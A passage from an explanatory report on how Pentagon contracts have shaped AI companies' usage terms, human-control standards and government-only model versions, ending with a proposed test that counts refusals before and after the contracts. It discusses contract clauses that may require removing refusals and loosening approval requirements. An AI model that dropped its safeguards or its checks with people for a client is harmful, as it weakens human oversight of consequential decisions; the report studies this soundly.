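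In one case, a military norm has entered a civilian company's rules. OpenAI's agreement uses the Pentagon's standard for human control, which requires "appropriate" judgement rather than approval. If the company used the same wording in contracts with police forces, hospitals or banks, a standard that the Pentagon left vague on purpose would apply to civilian decisions.

### Rules have changed more than design

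Military demand has clearly changed usage rules so far. Three of the four companies that won awards in 2025 accepted terms that let the government decide what is allowed, and the fourth lost its place. Military demand has also changed design, but only in versions made for the government. There is no evidence that the Pentagon has caused any civilian model to refuse less or ask for approval less often.

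That last finding is weak, because nobody outside the companies has looked for the change in the obvious way. The dispute itself makes a test possible. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed new terms in early 2026, and the Pentagon shut Anthropic out, so researchers could compare the civilian models of both groups before and after. They would put the same questions about weapons, targeting and surveillance to the old and new versions of each company's ordinary product and count the refusals:

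effect = change among the companies that signed − change at Anthropic

If refusals fell from 90 to 80 per cent at the companies that signed and from 92 to 88 per cent at Anthropic, the effect of signing would be an extra drop of 6 points. With 1,000 questions for each of the four results, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points, so 6 would just be detectable. The same method would work for how often a model stops to ask permission before acting.

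The comparison would still have problems. It would set only three companies against one, and Anthropic may change its models in response to the dispute, which would make it a poor baseline. Companies also revise their safeguards for other reasons, such as fear of hackers. They often withdraw old models, so researchers would have to rely on records of earlier tests unless the companies restored access.

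Contracts would help to explain any change that the test found, especially the clauses on whether the government and public versions share the same safety training and whether the supplier must remove refusals. Such details about Claude Gov became public in Lin's ruling only because Anthropic sued. The companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms have had no reason to go to court, so their versions remain the least known.
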